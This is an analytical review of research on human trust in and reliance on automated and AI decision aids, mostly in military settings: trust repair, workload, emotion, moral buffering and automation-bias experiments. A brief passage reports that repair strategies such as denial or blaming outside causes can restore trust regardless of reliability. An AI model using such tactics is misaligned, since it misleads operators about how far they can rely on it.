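In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found different groups. They had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm searching for survivors, and their model allowed trust to respond differently to good and bad performance. It put 59% of people in an "ambivalent" group and 33% in a "pessimistic" group, whose trust fell quickly and recovered slowly. The remaining 8%, about four people, were "optimistic", and their trust fell slowly and recovered quickly. The researchers stopped at three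 groups because a fourth would have contained only one person.

Williams and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's first session and used it to predict the second. The worst of these predictions had larger errors than the worst predictions from the models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups. They attribute this to people whose trust followed a different pattern in the second session. If a person's pattern can change within one sitting, it is a weak basis for assigning them to a job.

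### Is distrust a fault?

Disbelievers scored an average of 963 points out of 1,500, compared with 1,082 for Bayesian decision makers. All of the shortfall came from the joystick task. Disbelievers usually looked at the photographs before deciding, and the circle drifted while they looked. Their detection score was slightly higher than the other groups', but not statistically significantly so. That score also penalised slow reports, and Chung and Yang think disbelievers were probably more accurate but slower.

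Whether distrust was a fault therefore depends on which task matters more. The experiment offered twice as many points for the joystick task as for detection. A disbeliever's habits would suit an analyst who checks one target at a time better than an operator with several drones.

How much checking the detector needed also depended on whether it announced "Danger" or "Clear". With the 62% detector, only 10 of the 100 trials contained a threat. "Danger" was right in 8 of 44 cases and "Clear" in 54 of 56, so a sensible participant would have checked the alarms and mostly accepted the all-clears. A single trust rating cannot show that difference. The formula also counts false alarms and missed threats as the same kind of failure, which Chung and Yang list as a limitation.

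A person's decision to take over from a machine depends on the risk as well as on their trust in it. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of test flights by an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Some of the researchers work for Canada's defence research agency and air force. According to the paper, pilots take control when their trust falls below a threshold, which is low during taxiing and highest during landing. At take-off, one pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot. On the ground, a pilot sometimes took over out of impatience, because the system drove more gently than a human would.

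Two operators who trust a system equally might thus act differently because one of them sees more danger. This would help explain why recent meta-analyses have questioned the link between stated trust and reliance, as Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*. The flight evidence is thin because it comes from two pilots and three engineers who judged their trust afterwards from recordings.

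### Can a questionnaire predict the pattern?

Before the experiment, Chung and Yang's participants answered questions about 28 personal characteristics, seven of which differed between the groups. Disbelievers scored higher on neuroticism, expected less benefit from automation and were less inclined to believe that it performs almost perfectly. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect (having wide interests and a lively imagination) and "masculinity", a cultural scale about separate roles for men and women. All-or-none thinking about machines, a plausible cause of swings in trust, did not differ significantly between the groups.

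Chance alone would probably produce only one or two such differences in 28 tests. But none of the seven would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, and the results for oscillators come from only 14 people. Bhat and colleagues found that disbelievers were less extraverted and less agreeable, and expected less of the robot. The two studies agree most clearly on low expectations.

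Chung and Yang then used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of simple questions. It put 70% of people in the right group. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate without a questionnaire, because 91 of the 130 participants (70%) were in that group.

Chung and Yang emphasise that the tree identified 88% of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators, whereas the simple guess would miss all of them. This is a good defence of the tree if the purpose is to find those people. But since the tree finds nearly all of them and is still right only 70% of the time overall, it must misclassify about 40% of the Bayesian decision makers, who are the largest group. Around half of the people it flags as unusual would therefore be Bayesian decision makers.

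Even these figures may be too favourable, and the tree could do much worse on new participants. Chung and Yang say they tested it on a fifth of the participants, which would be 26 people, but no whole number out of 26 gives 70.0%. The published percentages do fit the full 130, but the researchers had used most of those people's data to build the tree. They had also used everyone's data to choose the seven characteristics.

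### Winning trust back

Researchers call a machine's attempts to regain a person's trust after a failure "trust repair". The machine may apologise, explain the failure, promise to do better or deny responsibility. Most experiments on repair use civilians, but *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) compared 64 civilians with 65 military personnel. Participants watched videos of a house search in which a small drone scouted ahead and advised them. Halfway through, the drone failed to warn them about a thief or a smoking bomb. For half of the participants, it then apologised and attributed the failure to a faulty sensor reading. Combining an apology with an explanation is among the most effective repairs, according to the review of earlier research in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026).

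On a six-point scale, civilians' trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the failure and then recovered to 3.29. Military participants' trust fell from 4.19 to 2.71 and recovered to 3.43. Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 points with the apology and by 0.34 without it. The apology had no statistically significant effect on the military group. Some of its members explained afterwards that soldiers often admit to being wrong but rarely say "I am sorry".

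That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that soldiers respond less to apologies than civilians do. Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and an effect can be statistically significant in one group but not the other even if the groups respond alike. Participants also watched only about five minutes of video and faced no danger.

Both groups also trusted the drone more when its advice included a level of certainty, such as 70%. This significantly reduced the fall in trust after the failure only among civilians.

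The reason for a failure also matters. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, sent 44 students on simulated reconnaissance missions behind a human or robot guide. In each mission an explosive went off nearby without hurting them. The guide then explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the fastest route because time was short. On a five-point scale, ratings of the guide's concern for the participant rose from 3.1 to 3.8 after the sensor explanation, back to their original level, but fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after the other explanation. The results were similar for human and robot guides. Operators may therefore forgive a machine more readily for a weak sensor than for putting speed ahead of their safety, even if their commander wanted speed.

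There are limits to how far a machine can repair trust after it fails. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with repeated failures in which no repair strategy returned trust to its earlier level. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes evidence that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise leaves trust lower than a simpler repair would have. Age may also make a difference. In the construction-style tasks described in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people aged 18 to 24, the age of many junior soldiers, reacted strongly to a robot's successes and failures, and soon lost the trust that its apology had restored. The repair lasted longer among those aged 25 to 30.

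Successfully repairing trust can also be a mistake, because trust should recover only if it has fallen too far. Some of the methods that work best have little to do with reliability. In one experiment cited in *When Robots Say No*, the most effective explanation blamed outside causes. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), denial was the best way to prevent a loss of trust after a failed delivery, while a long explanation was best at restoring trust already lost. One long explanation was that a smudge on the robot's cameras had caused the mistake and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. If that is true, it gives the user a good reason, which an apology does not, to put less weight on the old failure (a smaller wf in the Beta model).

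## How do stress, anger, boredom and attachment change supervision?

An operator's supervision can also change for reasons unrelated to how well the machine has performed. Someone who checks every recommendation at the start of a shift may check far fewer several hours later. How operators feel at the time can matter more than their personality. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, compared the two in 131 students who each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. Big Five scores predicted performance no better than chance, but how the students felt by the end of the session predicted how accurate they had been.

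Experiments on stress and boredom mostly measure what people do, while experiments on mood mostly measure how much people say they trust the machine. Stated trust only weakly predicts how much people rely on a machine, so a mood that raises trust ratings may not change how many errors the operator catches.

### Too much to do

Brady and colleagues note that stress reduces working memory and attention. A stressed operator therefore has less of both for comparing the machine's advice with other evidence. An overloaded operator might approve more recommendations because approving is quick.

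*The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) tested this with 101 students, who each supervised four simulated drones for an hour. The students had two main jobs, each with an automated aid that was right 80% of the time. In one, they counted green diamonds on a map. In the other, called weapon release, the aid marked tanks in a blurred picture as enemies, and the student decided whether to authorise the strike. Enemy tanks differed only slightly from friendly ones in width and barrel length. Some students had about 6 tasks a minute and others had 14. The extra tasks were minor ones, such as comparing pairs of digits.

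The busier students reported more distress and rated their workload at 57 out of 100, compared with 46 for the others. They were less accurate across the two main jobs (77% compared with 81%) and followed the aid's advice on the tanks less often (in 70% of cases compared with 75%). In a later paper on the experiment, *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (2020), Lin, Matthews and colleagues write that they had expected the busier students to follow the advice more often. They suggest that some people, especially the more conscientious, responded to the pressure by taking charge themselves.

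Some of the drop in reliance may come from how it was measured. Half of the students had to approve each recommendation before it took effect. For these students, a picture that timed out counted as not following the aid. Busy students left more pictures unopened, so they would have appeared less reliant even if they trusted the aid just as much.

Supervision did not improve the results on the tanks, the harder job. The students averaged 76% correct, but would have been right about 80% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. On the diamonds they averaged 82%, slightly better than the aid. These scores count all mistakes equally, so they do not show whether the students prevented the worst ones, such as strikes on friendly tanks.

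For the other half of the students, the aid acted on its own recommendation unless they chose differently within 20 or 30 seconds. These students, who were on the loop, left an average of 7.1 pictures unopened per job, against 5.1 for those who had to approve each recommendation. If the operator had to approve each strike, leaving a picture unopened meant no strike, but if the aid could act alone, it carried out its recommendation without anyone having looked at the picture.

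The US Army aviators described earlier reacted differently to pressure. They were more willing to hand a task to automation when they were busy. The difference may lie in how much work the automation saves. Handing over a whole task means the operator no longer has to do it, while an operator who has to open each picture and judge the aid's answer saves much less effort by trusting it.

Sudden changes in workload can also make people worse at monitoring. Brady and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened after a sudden drop and one in which it happened after a sudden rise. A drone crew can experience both in one shift if they watch a house for hours, carry out a strike, and then go back to watching.

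### Too little to do

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator drone pilot who described about 90% of the job as sheer boredom, including 12-hour watches over a single house. Psychologists have two main explanations for why attention fails in such work. One is that concentrating uses up a limited mental resource, even when little happens. The other is that tired people lower their standards to save effort. If the second is right, a tired operator might rely on the machine more.

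Wohleber's experiment used the same simulator as Lin's but gave people only about two tasks a minute. The aid was right 60% of the time for some participants and 86.7% for others. Over the two hours, participants' engagement (their energy, motivation and alertness) fell by about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large drop, but their distress did not change.

With the less reliable aid, accuracy on the tank pictures held steady for about 45 minutes, declined for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The decline was shorter and smaller with the more reliable aid. Participants could see their aircraft approaching the ends of their routes, so they probably made a final effort. If so, they still had some attention to spare, and part of the earlier decline came from low motivation.

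At first, people agreed with the aid's advice on the tanks more often than it was right, but by the end, when they were tired, they agreed less often than it was right. Wohleber attributes this to tired people dropping the extra task of judging the aid's advice, even though doing so hurts their results. Tired drivers in the driving studies that Wohleber cites were more likely to switch automation on, but they, like the aviators, could hand over a whole task.

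| | Busy session (Lin) | Quiet session (Wohleber) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Tasks per minute | 6 or 14 | About 2 |
| Reliability of the aid | 80% | 60% or 86.7% |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 46 with fewer tasks, 57 with more | 32 with the better aid, 40 with the worse |
| Distress | Higher with more tasks | No change |
| Agreement with the aid on tanks | Lower with more tasks | Fell during the session |

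Real shifts can be much longer and quieter. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, ran four-hour sessions in which the simulated vehicles needed the operator only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. Some read books, checked their phones or got up for snacks, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. Many also made work for themselves, spending 11% of the time on the simulation when it needed their input for only 5%.

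It is less clear how much the boredom harmed their performance. Cummings and colleagues write that reaction times generally "decreased" over the four hours, which would normally mean that people reacted faster, but Brady and colleagues cite the study as evidence of slower reactions. "Decreased" may have been a slip, but until someone checks the original data, the study is poor evidence that reactions either sped up or slowed down.

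The second-best participant scored only 1% below the best despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, according to Cummings and colleagues, or about 45% of it, according to Mkrtchyan and colleagues. This person switched regularly between the simulation and other things, paying just enough attention to step in when needed. MIT News concluded that operators perform better with a little distraction, although the best performer was distracted only about 10% of the time and the researchers did not assign participants to different levels of distraction. Hart, in *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, found that people who paid more attention to the simulation generally did better.

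Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to turn the second-best participant's habit into a way to help other operators. Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, with only six targets per session. In one session, they heard chimes that became more and less frequent in a regular cycle. The chimes did not improve performance, and some students found them confusing because they were already watching the screen. On average, the group was distracted only 12% of the time, perhaps because most of its members were less prone to boredom than the average American. The most distracted student scored above the group's average with the chimes. That is a reason to test the chimes on people who bore easily, but one person's score is not enough to show that they help.

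Giving operators something to do may work better than reminding them to pay attention. Wohleber describes an earlier experiment in which people became worse at spotting threat warnings during a simulated drone task lasting about half an hour. In a follow-up, participants could click to destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared. Weapons crews should not have to fire to stay alert, but harmless tasks might have the same benefit if they do not overload operators, as happened in Lin's experiment.

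### Fear and anger

Fear tends to make threats seem larger because frightened people feel uncertain and not in control. Anger can have the opposite effect, since angry people feel sure of what happened and whom to blame. In late 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues tested this in an experiment with 973 Americans. Those prompted to feel afraid gave higher estimates of the risk of terrorism and planned more precautions than those prompted to feel angry.

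The effect on operators is not obvious, because they usually face more than one danger. A frightened air-defence crew might overestimate the chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A drone operator whose main fear is killing civilians might become more cautious about approving a strike. Anger at the enemy could make that operator take the risk to civilians less seriously. These are guesses from general research on risk, which did not involve supervising machines.

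The evidence from people working with machines is weaker. Shirase (2026), in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, tried to make participants feel happy, interested, angry, sad or afraid before they screened X-ray images with an automated aid. Participants did feel some of these emotions, but none of the emotions had a significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. Participants' general readiness to trust machines strongly predicted their initial trust. In an online experiment, 143 people classified animals and plants with help from an AI that explained its answers. Feelings such as fear, anger and anxiety again made no significant difference to trust or reliance.

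These results are evidence against a large effect of ordinary bad feelings on how people use a decision aid, but they are weaker evidence about combat. A film clip or a confusing explanation is unlikely to produce anything like the fear of an incoming missile or the anger of someone who has just lost a friend, and creating such feelings in a laboratory would be unethical. In combat, the emotion is also directly connected to the decision, because the operator may be afraid of or angry with the people on the screen.

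### Mood and trust

The evidence that good moods influence trust is somewhat stronger. A 2011 study by Shirase's doctoral adviser found that happiness increased how much people trusted and liked a fictitious automated X-ray screener. Participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then used the screener and answered questions at five points during the task. Early on, only liking predicted whether they relied on the screener. Trust became a predictor later. How accurate they thought the screener was had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

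If the 2011 result is right, a cheerful operator may rely too much on an unfamiliar system before learning much about its record. A pleasant interface might have a similar effect. But Shirase's study used the same kind of task and found no link between happiness and either trust or reliance, so commanders have little reason to worry about cheerful crews. The 2011 result is more useful for evaluating new systems, because operators' first reactions may show how much they like a system rather than how well it works.

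### Sharing the blame with a machine

A machine's recommendation can also make an operator feel less responsible. The engineer Mary Cummings, one of the boredom researchers, warned that weapon-control software could act as a "moral buffer" between operators and the people they harm. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe how this could lead to worse decisions. An operator who approves a strike on their own judgement may feel intense guilt if it kills the wrong people, but one who followed the software can put some of the blame on it or on the commanders who authorised its use. Expecting less guilt weakens one motive for checking the target, often without the operator noticing.

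Moral buffering differs from automation bias that comes from overrating the machine. An operator could doubt a recommendation and still approve it because it protects them from blame. Showing that operator the system's error rate would do little good, because their approval doesn't depend on a false belief about the machine. Some ethicists also worry about a slower effect, "moral deskilling", in which people who rarely make hard ethical decisions become worse at them.

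There is indirect evidence that responsibility affects scrutiny. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had students do simulated flying tasks with an automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-bias errors than those who did not. Holding people accountable seems to make them check more, as the moral-buffering argument implies. But no lives depended on the students' decisions, and they may simply have wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of the researchers.

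Dobos and colleagues' own experiment gives some evidence on the other side. They showed 12 short videos to 81 cadets and trainee officers in Australia, who played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each video showed a person, sometimes aiming a rifle and sometimes carrying only a phone or camera. Participants were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some videos had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on whether participants fired, apparently because the participants trusted their own eyes.

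Advice that operators ignore cannot relieve them of much guilt, so moral buffering probably requires them to take the advice seriously. The experiment was not a strong test of moral buffering, because the labels named objects and did not recommend firing, which gave cadets little advice to blame. The cadets could also see the person for themselves, unlike an officer who approves a target from a list compiled from phone records and other data that nobody has time to check by eye. Moral buffering is most plausible when officers work from such lists. To test it there, researchers could keep the machine's advice the same, vary how answerable officers are for the outcome, and measure how much of the underlying evidence they examine.

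### Attachment to robots

For her doctoral research, completed in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they use to inspect and disarm explosives. They called the robots tools, but many also gave them names and talked about them as if they were people or pets. When an explosion destroyed a robot, some felt sad as well as angry about losing expensive equipment, and a few spoke of holding a funeral for the robot.

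Attachment would be dangerous if it led someone to approach a bomb in person instead of sending a robot, or led a team to take risks to recover a damaged robot. Carpenter's interviewees said that their feelings did not affect their decisions. They may well be right, since they know that the robot is there to be blown up in place of a person. But interviews alone cannot establish this, because people often misjudge what influences them, and a specialist would have good reason not to admit to risking lives for a machine.

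In at least one reported case, sympathy for a robot changed a decision. In 2007 the journalist Joel Garreau described an army test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. It kept crawling as it lost its legs, until the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. Stopping the test put nobody in danger, and a colonel with soldiers waiting to cross a real minefield might have acted differently.

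Bomb-disposal robots of this kind are mostly remote-controlled and give no advice, so these cases do not show whether attachment makes people accept a machine's mistakes. The 2011 finding that liking predicts early reliance suggests it might. The risk could be greater with an AI assistant that an operator talks to every day, but a study of soldiers' fondness for tracked robots is weak evidence for that.

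### Distress in drone crews

Drone crews usually work far from physical danger, but they may watch people for weeks before killing them and then see the results in detail. In 2014 the US Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues published a survey of 1,094 of the service's Predator and Reaper drone crew members. About 10.7% reported high distress, and 1.6% reported high levels of post-traumatic stress symptoms. Crew members named staff shortages, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours as the main causes of their stress. Commanders could therefore reduce much of the strain without changing the crews' missions.

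The figures are more than a decade old, and only about half of the people invited responded. The true rates could be higher if the most exhausted crew members ignored the survey, or lower if people with problems were more eager to report them. Crews may also understate their symptoms because a diagnosis can stop them from flying.

The survey did not measure how well people did their jobs, so it cannot show whether distressed crews make more mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from Wohleber's students. Their "distress" meant feeling tense and unsure of their performance during a simulation, which is much milder than a clinical problem. The more distressed students were less accurate on the tank pictures when their aid was right 60% of the time, but tended to be more accurate when they had the better aid. Brady and colleagues cite the study as showing that distress goes with worse detection,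 which is true only of the students with the less reliable aid.

Wohleber also writes that distressed students left more pictures unopened, but the published coefficients are negative, which would mean that they left fewer. Students rated their distress after the session, so struggling with a bad aid could have caused the distress rather than resulted from it.

### When emotion helps

The positive link between distress and accuracy with the better aid fits an old idea in psychology that worried people may try harder, and that the extra effort can more than make up for the distraction when the task is manageable. Armed forces might therefore not want perfectly calm operators, because an operator who feels nothing when approving a strike has one less reason to recheck the decision.

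Unease can also help an operator judge a warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. He later spoke of a gut feeling, but he also had reasons to doubt the warning. The system was new, and a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles. The feeling may have come from these reasons, or it may have given him time to think of them. His case is famous because he was right, and officers whose instincts misled them are less likely to be celebrated.

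An experiment that Antoine Bechara and his colleagues published in 1997 suggests how an operator's unease might develop. Players drew cards from four decks, two of which led to losses in the long run. Before they could explain what was wrong, players began to avoid the bad decks and to sweat slightly when about to draw from them. Later researchers asked more detailed questions and found that players often knew more than Bechara's team had thought. Either way, the players learned from seeing the result of every draw. Operators who rarely find out whether a strike hit the right person get much less of the feedback that would make their unease reliable.

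Reluctance to kill offers a different kind of protection. Cummings told MIT News that conscientious people might be good at monitoring during quiet periods but hesitate when the time came to fire. A general reluctance makes operators more cautious without helping them tell right strikes from wrong ones, so it stops some of both, as with operator A in the earlier example.

Unease about a particular target is more valuable if it responds to something real, such as a vehicle moving the wrong way, because it can then make the operator more skilled as well as more cautious. The operator can ask for another look before approving the strike without deciding whether to trust the unease. This works only if there is time and the operator's superiors do not treat the request as a failure of nerve.

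## Do military personnel defer to AI advice or disregard it?

Only a handful of experiments have tested whether military personnel defer to AI advice. Most found little sign of excessive deference, but some of them made deference unlikely and others could hardly have detected it. Writers on the law and ethics of war often assume that people who approve strikes will come to accept whatever AI recommends. As Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, they rarely offer evidence for this, and research outside the military suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when a lot is at stake.

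An experiment can reveal automation bias only if some of the machine's advice is wrong and participants can notice the errors, and algorithm aversion only if the advice is at least as good as the alternative. Few of the experiments met both conditions.

### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Participants could identify an aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more. The last five were harder, and one of the features could be completely hidden.

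Participants gave a first answer, received advice (except in one trial in nine), and then gave a final answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Whether the advice was right was set at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often participants changed their answer, which happened in 23% of the trials with advice.

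In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people followed the AI's wrong advice on the easier pictures, where everyone could see enough to work out the answer.

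| Easier pictures with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Right answers in the practice round | 77% | 52% |

The first pair of percentages divides the mistakes by all the trials with AI advice, including the half in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The adjusted rates are a better measure of automation bias because they cover only trials with wrong advice and allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets' adjusted error rate was less than half the civilians', and the 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians) do not overlap.

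The figures for rejecting correct advice are almost certainly too high. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures and received AI advice in four of every nine trials, which should give about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, close to the table's 1,592. The totals must therefore include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

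The size of the count also suggests that some of the rejections were not real. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these, or 89%, as rejections. If all 229 were real, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of these trials, although they had been right 77% of the time in practice.

A rough estimate of the true figure assumes that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were on the practice pictures. Right advice would then have contradicted them about 59 times. They switched about 29 times, so they would have rejected it about 30 times, which is half of those disagreements but only 6% of all trials. The estimate could be well off because the practice pictures had no time limit. Still, it leaves little support for the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed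 wrong advice, or that cadets and civilians were equally prone to do so.

This adviser's advice was no better than a coin toss, and most cadets could do better by themselves, so rejecting it was hardly a failing. The cadets had no way of knowing this, but it makes the experiment a poor test of algorithm aversion, even with the right count.

The finding on automation bias is sounder, though the reason for it is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets may instead have tried harder or been better at the task. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce, so some of them probably misunderstood the task or paid little attention. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice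 pictures measure skill only roughly. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

The cadets did respond to what they read about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when it had not, but hardly distinguished between AI (6.5%) and human analysts (6.1%). The civilians switched about equally often whatever they read. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, but the cadets switched much less often on either count.)

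Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to the information they had, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An operator who relies on a supplier's assurances about testing will be well calibrated only if those assurances are true.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They reasoned that complete novices might be wary of AI and experts would know its limits, but people in between might overestimate their understanding, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. They tested this with an index from 0 to 1 that combined a short quiz, familiarity with AI, and experience with using AI or programming. In their model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice rises from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%,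 then falls to 16% at the top.

The rise is better supported than the fall. The 16% figure appears to be a prediction for a perfect score, which no participant had. For the highest score in the summary table, .86, the published coefficients give about 19%, nearly the same as for people with the lowest scores. High scorers were also rare. Three-quarters of participants scored below about .31, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

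It is also unclear what level of knowledge goes with the most switching. The simple averages peak near the average knowledge score of .22, which would make typical members of the public the most easily swayed. The coefficients put the peak at about .42, which would mean that people who know a good deal more than most are the most easily swayed.

Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because half of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn address the bias more directly in a separate analysis of people who had done badly during practice, comparing switches from a wrong answer to a right one with switches from right to wrong. The share of switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as people's background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore do more to help people recognize good advice than to change how much advice they take.

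The cadets averaged .41 on a slightly different version of the index, compared with .25 for the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues argue that this puts them further along the curve towards good calibration. But the original model predicts the most switching at almost exactly .41, and the cadets switched much less than the civilians. Background in AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice when the researchers analysed the two groups together. That analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a hump-shaped one, but it does not support the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

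Attitudes toward AI are another possible explanation. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and to see many uses for it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, whereas among civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. The overall measure of attitudes did not predict whether people followed the AI's mistakes. Doubting AI's accuracy seems likely to protect against following its mistakes, but the measure mixed beliefs about accuracy with feelings about whether AI is exciting or sinister, which may explain the result.

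Among the 9,000 adults, people further to the political right were slightly more likely to switch after AI advice. The coefficient implies that the likelihood of switching rose from roughly 20% at the far left of an eleven-point scale to roughly 26% at the far right. Horowitz and Kahn included political views only in their models of AI advice, so the result may mean that people on the right are more open to advice of any kind.

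A similar problem would affect any study of the desire for revenge, because a vengeful officer might approve more strikes whoever recommended them. To show that vengefulness increases reliance on AI, researchers would have to find that it raises approval more when a machine makes the recommendation than when a person does.

### Trusting one's own eyes

The Australian experiment with 81 trainee officers, in which object labels had no detectable effect on decisions to shoot, was two experiments. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), explains that 54 trainees first watched clear videos. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected that the person's actions and weapon had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the videos and tested another 27 trainees.

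| Share of decisions that were right | Clear videos | Blurred videos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The report presents these as results for only half of the videos, but they match its totals for all of them.) Blurring the videos made the task harder but didn't make the trainees follow the labels. On the blurred videos, they did slightly better when the label was wrong than when it was right, presumably by chance.

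The samples were too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect. Each kind of label accompanied about 216 decisions in the first round, which used clear videos, and 108 in the second, which used blurred ones. Even if every decision had been independent, the difference between correct and wrong labels would have had a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in the first round and 12 in the second. The second round could easily have failed to detect a label that prevented one mistake in every ten decisions.

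The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels, because the briefing warned them that labels could be inaccurate or misleading. Dobos and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have decided to disregard all the labels. If so, the decision was sound, because wrong labels were as common as correct ones. Dobos and colleagues also think that people may prefer their own senses to an unfamiliar technology even when they believe it is probably accurate. An experiment that warned only half of the participants could distinguish between the two explanations.

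Trainees who trusted their own eyes still made mistakes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that the trainees seemed to hesitate before shooting, since those watching clear videos decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. However, the report's statistical model implies the reverse. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% if the person had a rifle and only 32% if the person had a camera. By that estimate, about two-thirds of trainees would have shot the person holding a camera.

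The two percentages most likely show how often each type of decision was right. On this reading, 96.1% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were correct, as were 68.9% of their decisions to shoot. This fits the other figures closely. Trainees would have fired in about 68% of the clear videos, although only about half called for it, and shot about 40% of the people holding a phone or a camera. In the blurred videos, they would have shot just over half of the people holding those objects.

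The researchers chose an unusually shaped camera because soldiers and AI systems both meet unfamiliar objects in real operations. A correct label was most valuable in these videos because it contradicted what many trainees thought they saw. They fired anyway, and most said afterwards that they had made the right decision. They were even more confident with the blurred videos, although they made more mistakes. In terms of the example of operators A and B, these trainees had a strong readiness to shoot, and the labels had no detectable effect on it.

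### Approving strikes on someone else's word

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to the work of officers who approve strikes without seeing the target. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

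Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system, especially when many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

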